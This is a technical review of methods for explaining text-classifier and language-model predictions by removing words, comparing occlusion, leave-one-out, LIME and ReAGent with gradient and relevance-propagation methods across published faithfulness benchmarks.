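The area between the curves is 0.10. The area between the random curve and the fully masked level of 0.50 is 0.25, so the method scores 40 per cent.

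These are some of the results for the smaller RoBERTa model on film reviews (SST-2) and on one of the collections of artificial stories (bAbI-2):

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 40.4% | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 45.3% | 98.3% |
| Leave-one-out, absolute values | 54.9% | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% | 136.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% | 136.0% |
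| Beam search | 187.3% | 139.2% |

A signed method can score above 100 per cent because it separates the words that support a label from those that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can make the model choose the wrong label, which is worse than guessing from a fully masked text. As printed, the procedure also calculates the scores for the correct label at every step, so a signed method keeps pushing the model away from the right answer even after the model has chosen a wrong one. Signed and absolute methods therefore aren't really comparable.

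Madsen and colleagues claim that explanations that use masking become consistently more faithful with their model. This implies a comparison with an ordinary model, but they give no scores for leave-one-out or beam search on one. They explain that their measure would be invalid there because the masked inputs would be unfamiliar to the model. That is a fair reason to omit the comparison, but it means nobody has observed the improvement.

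Their results show only that leave-one-out and beam search mostly scored higher than gradient methods on the same model, and even this is not entirely clear. On bAbI-2, leave-one-out and integrated gradients are practically tied. Beam search chooses its masking order to score well on this kind of test. Leave-one-out used the mask token, which the model had seen in training, while integrated gradients started from the zero vector, which it had not.

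It is still reasonable to expect better scores from a model that can read masked text. A better check would use a task with planted clue words, so that the right explanation is known in advance. It would measure whether leave-one-out finds the clues more often after masked fine-tuning, without using a test that masks words.

### Which model do the scores explain?

However, retraining produces a different model from the one people wanted explained. If a classifier rejected someone's insurance claim, the scores from a new classifier with different weights may not reveal why.

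Madsen and colleagues reply that developers should deploy the retrained model, so that the model they test is also the one that makes the decisions. This is a good answer for a new system, because the training lowers accuracy only slightly. It doesn't help with decisions that an older model has already made, or with a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Madsen and colleagues accept that developers have to plan for explanations in advance.

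This reply doesn't work for remove-and-retrain tests, because nobody deploys the models trained in them. Hooker and colleagues (2019) introduced the original version, ROAR. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, the investigator removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far performance falls. Inputs with gaps then resemble the data the new model was trained on. Pham and colleagues used a test of this kind to compare deletion with sampled replacements.

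However, the fresh model's accuracy depends on what information remains in the data, whether or not the original model used it. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original classifier relies on "superb" and ignores "brilliant". A faithful explanation gives "superb" the top score. After the investigator masks that word everywhere, the fresh model learns to use "brilliant" and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation appears worthless. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in their embeddings, where another dimension became dominant after they removed the original dominant one and retrained.

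Recursive ROAR, which Madsen and other colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with this redundancy. It masks a tenth of the tokens, trains a new model, calculates new scores with that model, and repeats. "Brilliant" would then be the next word masked, and accuracy would finally fall. But each round explains a different model, so the final result describes a series of models and the data they share. Training them all also takes a lot of compute.

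Both versions can also leak the correct label. Suppose a method tends to mark early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones. A newly trained model could then classify the masked reviews from the position of the gaps, and its accuracy would stay high even if the method had found the right words.

The two kinds of test can disagree considerably:

| Method | SST-2, recursive ROAR | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning |
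|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 26.1% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 96.3% |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 32.9% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 98.3% |

Madsen and colleagues say that their approach drastically outperforms recursive ROAR. Their higher scores don't establish this, because higher scores don't make a test better, and the models differ as well as the tests. The choice of test does matter, since on bAbI-2 the plain gradient scores well above integrated gradients under recursive ROAR but slightly below under masked fine-tuning.

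### Correcting the output instead

Retraining is harder for the large models that generate text because most of them have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest teaching them one in further training, or explaining in the prompt that some words are redacted, but they leave this to future work.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper method, MCal, which leaves the model frozen and corrects its outputs. Their target is missingness bias, the shift in predicted labels that gaps cause. If z is the list of raw scores, one per label, the corrected scores are

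R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. The program fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. For a question with four possible answers, this means fitting only 20 numbers, and the fitting has no false optima to get stuck in. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing words.

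A correction of this kind works well when missing words shift every prediction in the same direction. If masking half of the words always lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 2, adding 2 back solves the problem. But the correction can't separate a good review from a bad one if both get the same raw scores after masking. Retraining might teach the model to tell them apart.

MCal may also do little for leave-one-out, where every altered text is missing one word and so gets the same correction. With two labels, if that correction only shifts the log-odds and multiplies them by a positive number, the ranking of the words doesn't change. MCal is more flexible, since it can weight the two raw scores separately, but it should help more with methods like LIME that remove many words at once.

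Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, in tests on medical images, patient records and exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering the questions. The comparison favours MCal in two ways. First, MCal used a separate correction for each share of missing features, while retraining produced a single model for all of them. With only one correction, MCal typically did worse than retraining. Second, the retrained models learned from inputs in which each feature had a 50% chance of being removed. In a text of 100 words, this nearly always removes 40 to 60 words, so the training includes almost no texts that are missing 10 or 90.

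The measure of bias is also easy to satisfy, since a model that ignored the damaged texts and guessed labels at random in the right proportions would show no bias. MCal also improved accuracy for every share of missing features, which is more reassuring. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial. Their results support this for the skew between labels, but not for every other effect of gaps inside a model.

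There is little evidence about how the correction affects explanations for text. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP picked out features that better preserved the corrected model's confidence. For text, Sridhar and colleagues show heat maps for selected exam questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. In a question about the side effects of cancer drugs, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of harm from one of the drugs, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only gives the location of the pain. The new heat map is more plausible to a doctor, but Sridhar and colleagues agree that its faithfulness still needs testing.

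## Do removal methods score words worse than gradient and relevance-propagation methods?

Removal methods do worse than relevance propagation in some tests on recurrent networks, but there is no good evidence that they do worse in general, and their results against gradient methods are mixed. Most of the evidence against them comes from two studies of pre-BERT networks. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues recommended relevance propagation and two other methods over plain omission and occlusion. In 2019, Arras and colleagues called occlusion unreliable after it failed a subtraction task. Both studies used tests that don't remove words, so their results deserve more weight than most.

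### Finding the right sentence

Poerner and colleagues trained classifiers to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative and to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They shuffled the sentences of the test texts, joined them ten at a time and had the classifier label these hybrid documents. If it labels a hybrid "electronics", an explanation method gets a hit when the word it scores highest for that label comes from a post about electronics.

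The study covered five networks: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler recurrent network with gates), a "quasi-recurrent" version of each that relies partly on convolution, and a convolutional network, or CNN. The CNN reads five words at a time and keeps only the strongest response of each of its detectors. Besides removing single words, Poerner and colleagues removed windows of three and seven words and gave each word the average drop over all the windows that contained it. These are the hit rates in per cent for three of the networks:

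| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 66 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Length of the gradient | 61 | 67 | 68 | 45 | 25 | 79 |
| Gradient times input | 88 | 81 | 86 | 79 | 59 | 89 |
| Omission, one word | 79 | 85 | 61 | 78 | 54 | 82 |
| Omission, seven words | 92 | 91 | 70 | 79 | 77 | 84 |
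| Occlusion, one word | 80 | 74 | 61 | 78 | 60 | 82 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 92 | 93 | 70 | 78 | 74 | 84 |
| LRP | 92 | 91 | 86 | 82 | 79 | 89 |
| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 91 | 85 | 83 | 89 |

A random word does well on Yelp because the dataset has only two labels, and the classifier tends to choose the one that fits most sentences.

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in this study, had the best results for eight of the ten combinations of network and collection. It is an extreme removal method that gives the classifier 3,000 random snippets of one to six words from the text, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words present, as LIME does. The hybrid test is therefore evidence only against removing one word at a time. LRP beat one-word omission in nine of the ten combinations. It also beat one-word occlusion in nine and tied in the tenth. Gradient times input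 beat one-word omission in seven, though three of those leads were three points or less. The length of the gradient lost to one-word omission in nine.

Poerner and colleagues suggest redundancy as the reason, because a text can contain more relevant words than the window covers. The LSTM's newsgroup results fit this well, since omission improved from 54 to 77 per cent when the window grew from one word to seven. On Yelp, seven-word omission matched or beat LRP on all four recurrent networks. But the test only requires the top word to be in the right sentence, so a wide window isn't penalised for blurring the scores of neighbouring words. Part of the improvement could also come from averaging over seven removals, which may smooth out noise.

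One-word removal did worse than picking a word at random for the CNN on Yelp, at 61 per cent against 66. Redundant words are especially harmful to removal methods here because the CNN keeps only each detector's strongest response. Suppose a detector for praise responds with a strength of 5.0 to "superb" and 4.9 to "brilliant". Removing "superb" lowers the response by just 0.1, while a gradient method credits "superb" with the full 5.0. This explains very low scores, but not a score below chance.

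The output measure may explain more of the difference. Poerner and colleagues recorded the drop in the raw score of the predicted label. With two labels, a word can support "positive" by lowering the raw score for "negative", which this measure would miss. On the same CNN, gradient times input had a hit rate of 86 per cent with raw scores and 95 per cent with probabilities, but the study didn't try removal with probabilities. Omission and occlusion also have identical hit rates in all nine CNN comparisons, although deleting a word brings its neighbours together and should change what a five-word window contains. A single calculation may have produced both sets of figures by mistake.

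The gaps were widest when Poerner and colleagues checked whether each method's top-scoring word was on a person's list of relevant words for the post. For the quasi-recurrent LSTM, one-word occlusion picked a listed word in 10 per cent of posts, while LRP did so in 81 per cent. Human lists miss some valid clues, such as the surname "Kolstad", but these omissions are unlikely to explain a 71-point gap.

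### Finding the subject of a verb

The second test of Poerner and colleagues requires a method to find one particular word. A network reads the part of a Wikipedia sentence that comes before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb should be singular ("encourages") because the subject is "link". An explanation scores a hit if "link" has the highest score. These are the hit rates in per cent for sentences where the network predicted correctly:

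| Method | GRU | Quasi-recurrent GRU | LSTM | Quasi-recurrent LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Last word before the verb | 66 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| LIMSSE | 62 | 62 | 67 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 62 | 73 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 90 | 87 | 78 | 84 |
| Omission, one word | 81 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| Occlusion, one word | 91 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| LRP | 90 | 90 | 86 | 91 |

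LIMSSE, which did best on the hybrid test, does no better here than always choosing the last word. Its snippets have at most six words, so it can't detect that a distant noun determines the verb's form. Wide windows no longer help either. Seven-word occlusion falls to between 63 and 65 per cent because it blurs scores across neighbouring words, and this test requires finding one exact word.

Omission does worse than LRP on all four networks. It matches gradient times input on the GRU and beats it on the other three, including by 24 points on the quasi-recurrent LSTM. One-word occlusion is much closer to LRP. It beats LRP by one point on the GRU, ties with it on the LSTM and trails it by five points on the two quasi-recurrent networks.

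The comparison between omission and occlusion is the best evidence that broken syntax harms removal scores. Both methods remove the same words from the same sentences and measure the same output, but omission closes the gap and occlusion leaves it open. Omission scored between 4 and 10 points lower. Deleting "link" leaves "the provided by the editor above", while occlusion keeps an empty place where a noun could have been. Poerner and colleagues offer broken syntax as the explanation only as an assumption, and their hybrid documents support it indirectly. Grammar matters less for topic and sentiment, where omission was usually about as good as occlusion or better. On the Yelp LSTM, omission scored 85 and occlusion 74.

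LRP has a clearer lead when the network gets the verb wrong. If the network predicts a plural verb by mistake, a good explanation should presumably point to a plural noun that misled it. LRP's top word was a noun with the predicted number in 52 to 63 per cent of such cases, compared with 44 to 50 for one-word occlusion and 43 to 45 for omission. This difference matters more than the near-ties on correct predictions, because people often want an explanation when a model has made an error. The test is a little unfair, though, because it counts only nouns. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but a method that points to it gets no credit.

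### Subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues designed a task for which anyone can work out the right scores. An LSTM reads a list of numbers and subtracts one of them from another. Each position in the list has two slots. The two numbers that matter go into the first slot, all the others go into the second, and the unused slot holds a zero:

(0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.8), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.5)

The correct output is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A correct explanation gives the second position 0.9, the fourth −0.6 and the rest zero, so the scores add up to the output. Occlusion scores each position by putting zeros in both its slots.

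Arras and colleagues trained 50 very small LSTMs, each with one hidden unit, on lists of 4 to 10 positions and explained their outputs on lists of 13 or 14. Another 50 learned to add the two numbers instead. On addition, occlusion, LRP and gradient times input all placed more than 99 per cent of their total score (ignoring signs) on the two numbers that mattered. These are the average results on subtraction:

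| Method | Correlation with the first number | Correlation with the second number | Share of the score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

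Occlusion did only slightly better than a method that gave every position the same score, which would place about 15 per cent on the two numbers.

But most versions of LRP failed as well. An LSTM's gates multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1, and LRP needs a rule for dividing the product's relevance between the gate and the signal. If the product has a relevance of 2, the first rule in the table gives the signal 2 and the gate 0, while the equal split gives each 1. Only the first rule worked. The other three Arras and colleagues tried, including one based on absolute values, also failed on addition, which occlusion passed. So the study supports LRP with the first rule, not relevance propagation in general.

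Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion passed addition but failed subtraction because the network had always been given two numbers that mattered and handled inputs badly when one was missing. This may explain the weak correlation with the second number, but it can't fully explain the failure, because about three quarters of the score went to positions whose numbers don't matter. Blanking one of those positions leaves both important numbers in place.

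A more likely cause for that part is the blank position. Every position in training held one number, so the networks were never trained on a position with zeros in both slots. In the subtraction task, all the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, so a blank falls outside their range. In the addition task, they lie between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so zero is in the middle of the range. The networks' mean squared error was below 0.0001, so they were typically off by about 0.01 whatever the irrelevant numbers were. Replacing an irrelevant 0.8 with 0.6 should therefore change the output very little. If so, a removal method that draws replacements from the data would have given these positions scores near zero, and the failure shows that zero was a bad baseline for this network. Order also matters in subtraction but not in addition, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment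 that changed the number range and the role of order separately.

The task also suits gradient methods particularly well. The derivative of a − b with respect to a is 1, and multiplying it by a gives exactly the right score, so gradient times input is almost bound to succeed on any network that has learned the task smoothly. It would do badly on a task where the output saturates. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the output here is a linear function of the input, and they treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

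### Tests that delete words

In the same paper, occlusion came first in a test on film reviews. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had also analysed. From sentences that the network had labelled correctly, they deleted up to three words, starting with the one that most supported the correct label. From sentences it had labelled wrongly, they deleted the words that counted most against the correct label, which should raise accuracy. They put the results on a scale where random deletion is 0 and occlusion measured by probability is 100:

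| Method | Correctly labelled sentences | Wrongly labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, all relevance to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, three other rules | −3 to 15 | −1 to 11 |
| Occlusion by raw score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion by probability | 100 | 100 |

Occlusion's first place is weak evidence that it scores words better, because leave-one-out and the test measure almost the same thing. If a test deletes one word and records how far the probability falls, no method can beat leave-one-out, which ranks words by exactly this fall. It would rank first even if the probability fell only because deleting the word broke the grammar. Arras and colleagues use occlusion as the top of their scale for this reason.

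LRP reached 97 without removing anything. It needs one forward and one backward pass, and it found nearly the same words as a method that tries every removal. LRP explains the raw score, and when occlusion also uses the raw score, the two methods are nearly level in the right-hand column, at 49 and 50. Switching occlusion to probabilities raises its result to 100. For these sentences, the choice of output measure mattered far more than the choice between occlusion and LRP.

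In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) extended the test to five deleted words and found much the same result. They acknowledge that the shortened sentences may be partly ungrammatical.

Leave-one-out is guaranteed an advantage only for the first word removed, because it scores each word by removing it from the intact text. It ranked behind both LIME and SHAP in Zhou and Shah's longer deletion test. The effect is even stronger for images. In a test in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) that greys out more and more of a photograph, ranking the regions by single occlusions did worse than a random order on all four networks.

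Deletion tests don't always favour removal methods. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested explanations of a simple feedforward network that classified film reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. One test measured the share of a text's words that had to be deleted before the predicted label changed, with a lower share being better. In a second test, crowd workers saw the text with the ten or twenty highest-scoring words highlighted and guessed which label the network had given, correct or not.

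| Method | Film reviews: words deleted | Newsgroups: words deleted | Film reviews: workers' accuracy | Newsgroups: workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% | 25.9% | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Omission | 6.4% | 26.6% | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient with its sign | 6.4% | 22.3% | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Omission and the gradient are practically tied on film reviews, and the gradient is better on newsgroups. Nguyen also measured the average fall in probability over the first ten deletions. Omission did better on both collections by this measure, though only in the fourth decimal place (0.1422 against 0.1418 on newsgroups). We would expect this pattern if omission ranks the first few words well and later words less well. The evidence in the newsgroup posts is spread over many words, so about a quarter of the text must be deleted before the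 label changes.

Nguyen's study also includes a logistic regression model, whose weights give the true contribution of every word. Omission ranks the words correctly for this model because their effects add up. The feedforward network presumably takes word counts as input too, and if so, broken grammar from deletions can't affect its output. Even under these favorable conditions, omission did no better than the gradient overall.

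An implementation choice can also reverse a result. Poerner and colleagues report that when Ancona and colleagues (2017) ran a deletion test on a sentiment LSTM, occlusion and gradient times input tied for first and LRP did worse. Arras and colleagues reply that this version of LRP passed relevance through the gates with ordinary gradients, which breaks LRP's rule that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

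### Conflicting results for BERT

The strongest evidence for gradients on a transformer comes from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They explained BERT, CNN and LSTM classifiers on three collections: sentence pairs (e-SNLI), film reviews and tweets. To test faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens, then the next tenth, and so on until nothing was left, and measured the area under the performance curve. Lower is better, because the classifier should fail quickly. (The printed formula gives the area of the performance drop, for which higher would be better, but the published figures follow the first reading.) For BERT, the results were:

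| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Gradient times input, average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Gradient times input, length | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Length of the gradient | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best for all three models and all three tasks. But one of the gradient methods in this table is as weak as occlusion. Gradient times input produces one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, and the "average" version takes their mean. The mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it ranks words in the same order as the standard dot product. The "length" version squares the numbers, which removes their signs, before adding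 them.

In all nine combinations of model and collection, every score that ignores the sign beats every score that keeps it, so the difference comes from the sign rather than from the use of gradients. (This counts one averaged version of the plain gradient as unsigned. Its results are almost identical to those for the gradient's length, probably because the software took absolute values first.) Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging over many dimensions smooths out the differences between words, but that can't explain the poor results for occlusion, which produces only one number per word.

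Signed scores should do well in this test, as they did in the masking tests of Madsen and colleagues. But here, masking the film-review words with the highest occlusion scores damaged BERT less than masking random words did, which is strange because occlusion measures damage. The film-review test has only 199 reviews and the figures vary a lot between training runs, but the same split appears on the larger collections. One possible cause is that the signed scores referred to a different label from the one the test measured. The study is weak evidence against removal until someone explains the pattern.

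*Look at the Variance!* has the opposite result, also for BERT and film reviews. It deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 IMDB sentences and tracked the effect on the classifier. Lower is again better:

| Method | BERT | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol with sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Gradient times input | 0.682 | 0.529 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |
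| Length of the gradient | 0.684 | 0.541 |

The paper's own method, Sobol, removes random sets of words and measures how much of the variation in the output involves each word. All three removal methods did better than all the gradient methods, and occlusion did best by a wide margin. Adding a sign to the Sobol scores improved them on both models, whereas signed scores were always worse than unsigned ones in the results of Atanasova and colleagues.

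This test has the usual bias towards methods that delete words, and it favours those that delete only a few at a time, as the test does. Sobol normally removes half of the words at a time. When it removed only about a twentieth, its result for BERT improved from 0.662 to 0.527, level with occlusion.

The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same IMDB experiment with the same figures, so it shouldn't count as a second, more recent result. *DeepFaith* (2025) has newer figures, with ten faithfulness scores per method for classifiers of IMDB reviews. On these scores, occlusion does about as well as Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. The two methods differ by at most 0.035 on any of the ten scores for an LSTM and 0.007 for a transformer.

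None of these comparisons applies LRP to a transformer. Attention, like an LSTM's gates, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for those products too, and results on the subtraction task showed how much the choice of rule can matter. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) is about methods of this kind, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about LRP's disagreement with removal scores, though disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

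### Which version of the claim survives?

The best-supported claim is limited to gated recurrent networks, where deleting one word at a time finds the decisive word less reliably than LRP does, provided that LRP gives the gates no relevance. This holds for hybrid documents and verb agreement, and neither test itself relies on deleting words. For one-word occlusion, the claim holds on hybrid documents and wrongly predicted verbs, but barely holds on correctly predicted verbs. The subtraction task is weaker evidence than it seems, because its result may depend on using zero as the stand-in.

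The claim that removal methods score words worse than gradient methods do fails for gradient methods as a group. Gradient length was among the worst methods in Poerner and colleagues' tests and among the best in Atanasova and colleagues' test, so its rank depends on the test. For BERT, the study that favours gradients has an unexplained problem with signs, and the one that favours occlusion uses a test that resembles occlusion, so neither settles the question. A fair comparison would need planted clues and a classifier that has learned to handle missing words.

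LRP is the better choice for someone who can inspect an LSTM, and it takes much less compute. Someone who can only run a model has to remove words. The results suggest that replacing a word with a placeholder is safer than deleting it when grammar matters. Removing a wider window of words helps when the evidence is spread over several neighbouring words, but makes it harder to tell which word was decisive.

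## How are words removed to explain generated text?

To explain a generated answer, investigators usually keep the original answer fixed, remove part of the prompt, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. A classifier gives each label a probability directly, but a language model only gives probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the answer so far. For a prompt x and an answer R with tokens r_1 to r_m,

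log p(R|x) = Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_(t−1)).

The score of part i of the prompt is log p(R|x) − log p(R|x∖i), where R is the original answer, x is the full prompt and x∖i is the prompt with part i removed. The model is run once on the altered prompt followed by the original answer, which gives the probability of every answer token without generating new text.

Suppose a prompt contains two source sentences, "The museum opened in 1931" and "Admission is free on Sundays", and a question about both facts. The model answers "It opened in 1931. You can visit free on Sundays."

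| Sources in the prompt | Probability of the first statement | Probability of the second, given the first | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| Only the one about Sundays | 0.02 | 0.90 | −4.02 |
| Only the one about 1931 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −2.12 |

For the whole answer, the source about 1931 scores 3.69 and the source about Sundays scores 1.79. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also scores each statement separately. In this example, each source gets its full score for one statement and zero for the other. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the scores for single tokens or statements always add up to the score for the whole answer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses log-perplexity, which averages over the tokens, so answers don't get larger scores just for being long.

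A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the investigator also has to choose which one to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response.

Scoring statements separately can hide a source's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", where the prompt contains the year of birth. Removing that source hardly affects the second statement, because the first still supplies the year. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a score has no meaning until the investigator specifies whether the earlier part of the answer counts as given. In this example, a low score means only that the model no longer needed the source once it had written "1990", even though the source may have supplied that year.

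### Gaps in left-to-right models

Most models that generate text learned to predict the next token of complete texts, so they have no mask token and no practice with gaps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange incomplete text is to Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. They calculated how improbable the model found 200 film-review sentences and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of them exceeded. They then removed 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many of the altered sentences exceeded the threshold. These are the ranges for three attribution methods:

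| What replaces the tokens | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Edited attention mask | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Words written by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The mask token was one of the best replacements for removed words in BERT, but it is one of the worst for the instruction-tuned Gemma model. This may be partly because Gemma assigns a low probability to the mask token itself, regardless of how the token affects the rest of the sentence.

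Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the fine-tuned model's low figures as a sign of resilience. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect strange text. The fine-tuned model may therefore detect such text poorly, so its low figures don't show that it handles gaps well.

### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, fill the gaps with real words. Their method scores the prompt tokens for one output token at a time:

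1. Give every prompt token a random score.
2. Choose 30 per cent of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts for those positions.
3. Record Δp, the drop in the probability of the output token.
4. Add log((1 + Δp)/(1 − Δp)) to the running total of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from the total of every other token.
5. Turn the totals into scores that add up to one, using softmax.
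6. Replace the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores. If the output token is still among the model's three most probable choices, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If the probability drops by 0.6, the score of each replaced token rises by 1.39 and the score of every other token falls by 1.39. An irrelevant token gains as much as an important one when both are replaced together, so it takes many rounds to tell them apart.

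The search averaged between 108 and 364 rounds across the six models tested. Each round runs the model twice, once for the replacement and once for the stopping test, and Zhao and Shan average the results of three searches. At 244 rounds per search, explaining one output token takes about 1,500 runs. Their prompts average 35 to 50 tokens, and leave-one-out takes at most 51 runs for a prompt of that length. For five of the six models, the standard deviation of the number of rounds is larger than the average, so many searches must end early, perhaps while the scores are still close to random.

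Zhao and Shan tested models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on three tasks. In LongRA, the model completes a pair such as Japan and Tokyo despite a distracting sentence. In TellMeWhy, it answers questions about short stories, and in WikiBio it continues a biography. To test faithfulness, they set random entries of each token's embedding to zero, with a probability equal to the token's score, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. The figures are logarithms of the result relative to random scores, so zero means no better than random:

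| Method | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| Gradient times input | 1.42 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| Attention weights | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 |

ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 averages by task or by model, including those from a second test that keeps the high-scoring tokens. But the seven methods it was compared with don't include leave-one-out, the obvious alternative.

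The test depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. After hundreds of rounds, softmax can give one token a score close to 1, and the test erases that token almost completely. If a method gives 36 tokens about 0.03 each, the test barely changes the prompt, even if the tokens are ranked in the same order. One of Zhao and Shan's experiments fits this explanation. When they used random words instead of RoBERTa's predictions, the search took 3,126 to 4,878 rounds on average, and the results on this test improved for all six models. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that natural replacements make the scores more faithful.

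The LongRA result for the smallest GPT model ranges from 1.48 to 4.01 depending on the settings, although Zhao and Shan report that the settings hardly matter. The published main result is 4.01, which matches the entry for five searches, but Zhao and Shan write that they used three. One of the two entries for three searches with the same replacement rate and limit on rounds is 1.48, lower than the results for three gradient methods on the same test (1.79 to 1.87).

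### Testing explanations with rewritten text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use replacement words to test explanations rather than to produce them. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the words that an explanation ranks highest, to see whether this changes the prediction of the model being explained. They trained three editors, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6 billion parameters, on texts with 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens masked. Each training example also included the text's label and the unmasked original.

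In the test, the editor receives a text with its top tenth of tokens masked, along with the label that the first model considered second most likely. It fills the gaps to suit that label. If the prediction doesn't change, the investigator masks another tenth, up to half of the text. An explanation does better if the editor needs to rewrite less. These are the average percentages of tokens masked for 200 texts per collection, averaged over the three editors:

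| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2 | Instruction-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-tuned: AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
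| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

Leave-one-out does well here without a built-in advantage, since the test doesn't delete words. On the two collections of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), it does nearly as well as the length of the gradient for both models. Integrated gradients does no better than random on the fine-tuned model, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps between the zero vector and the real input, which may be too few.

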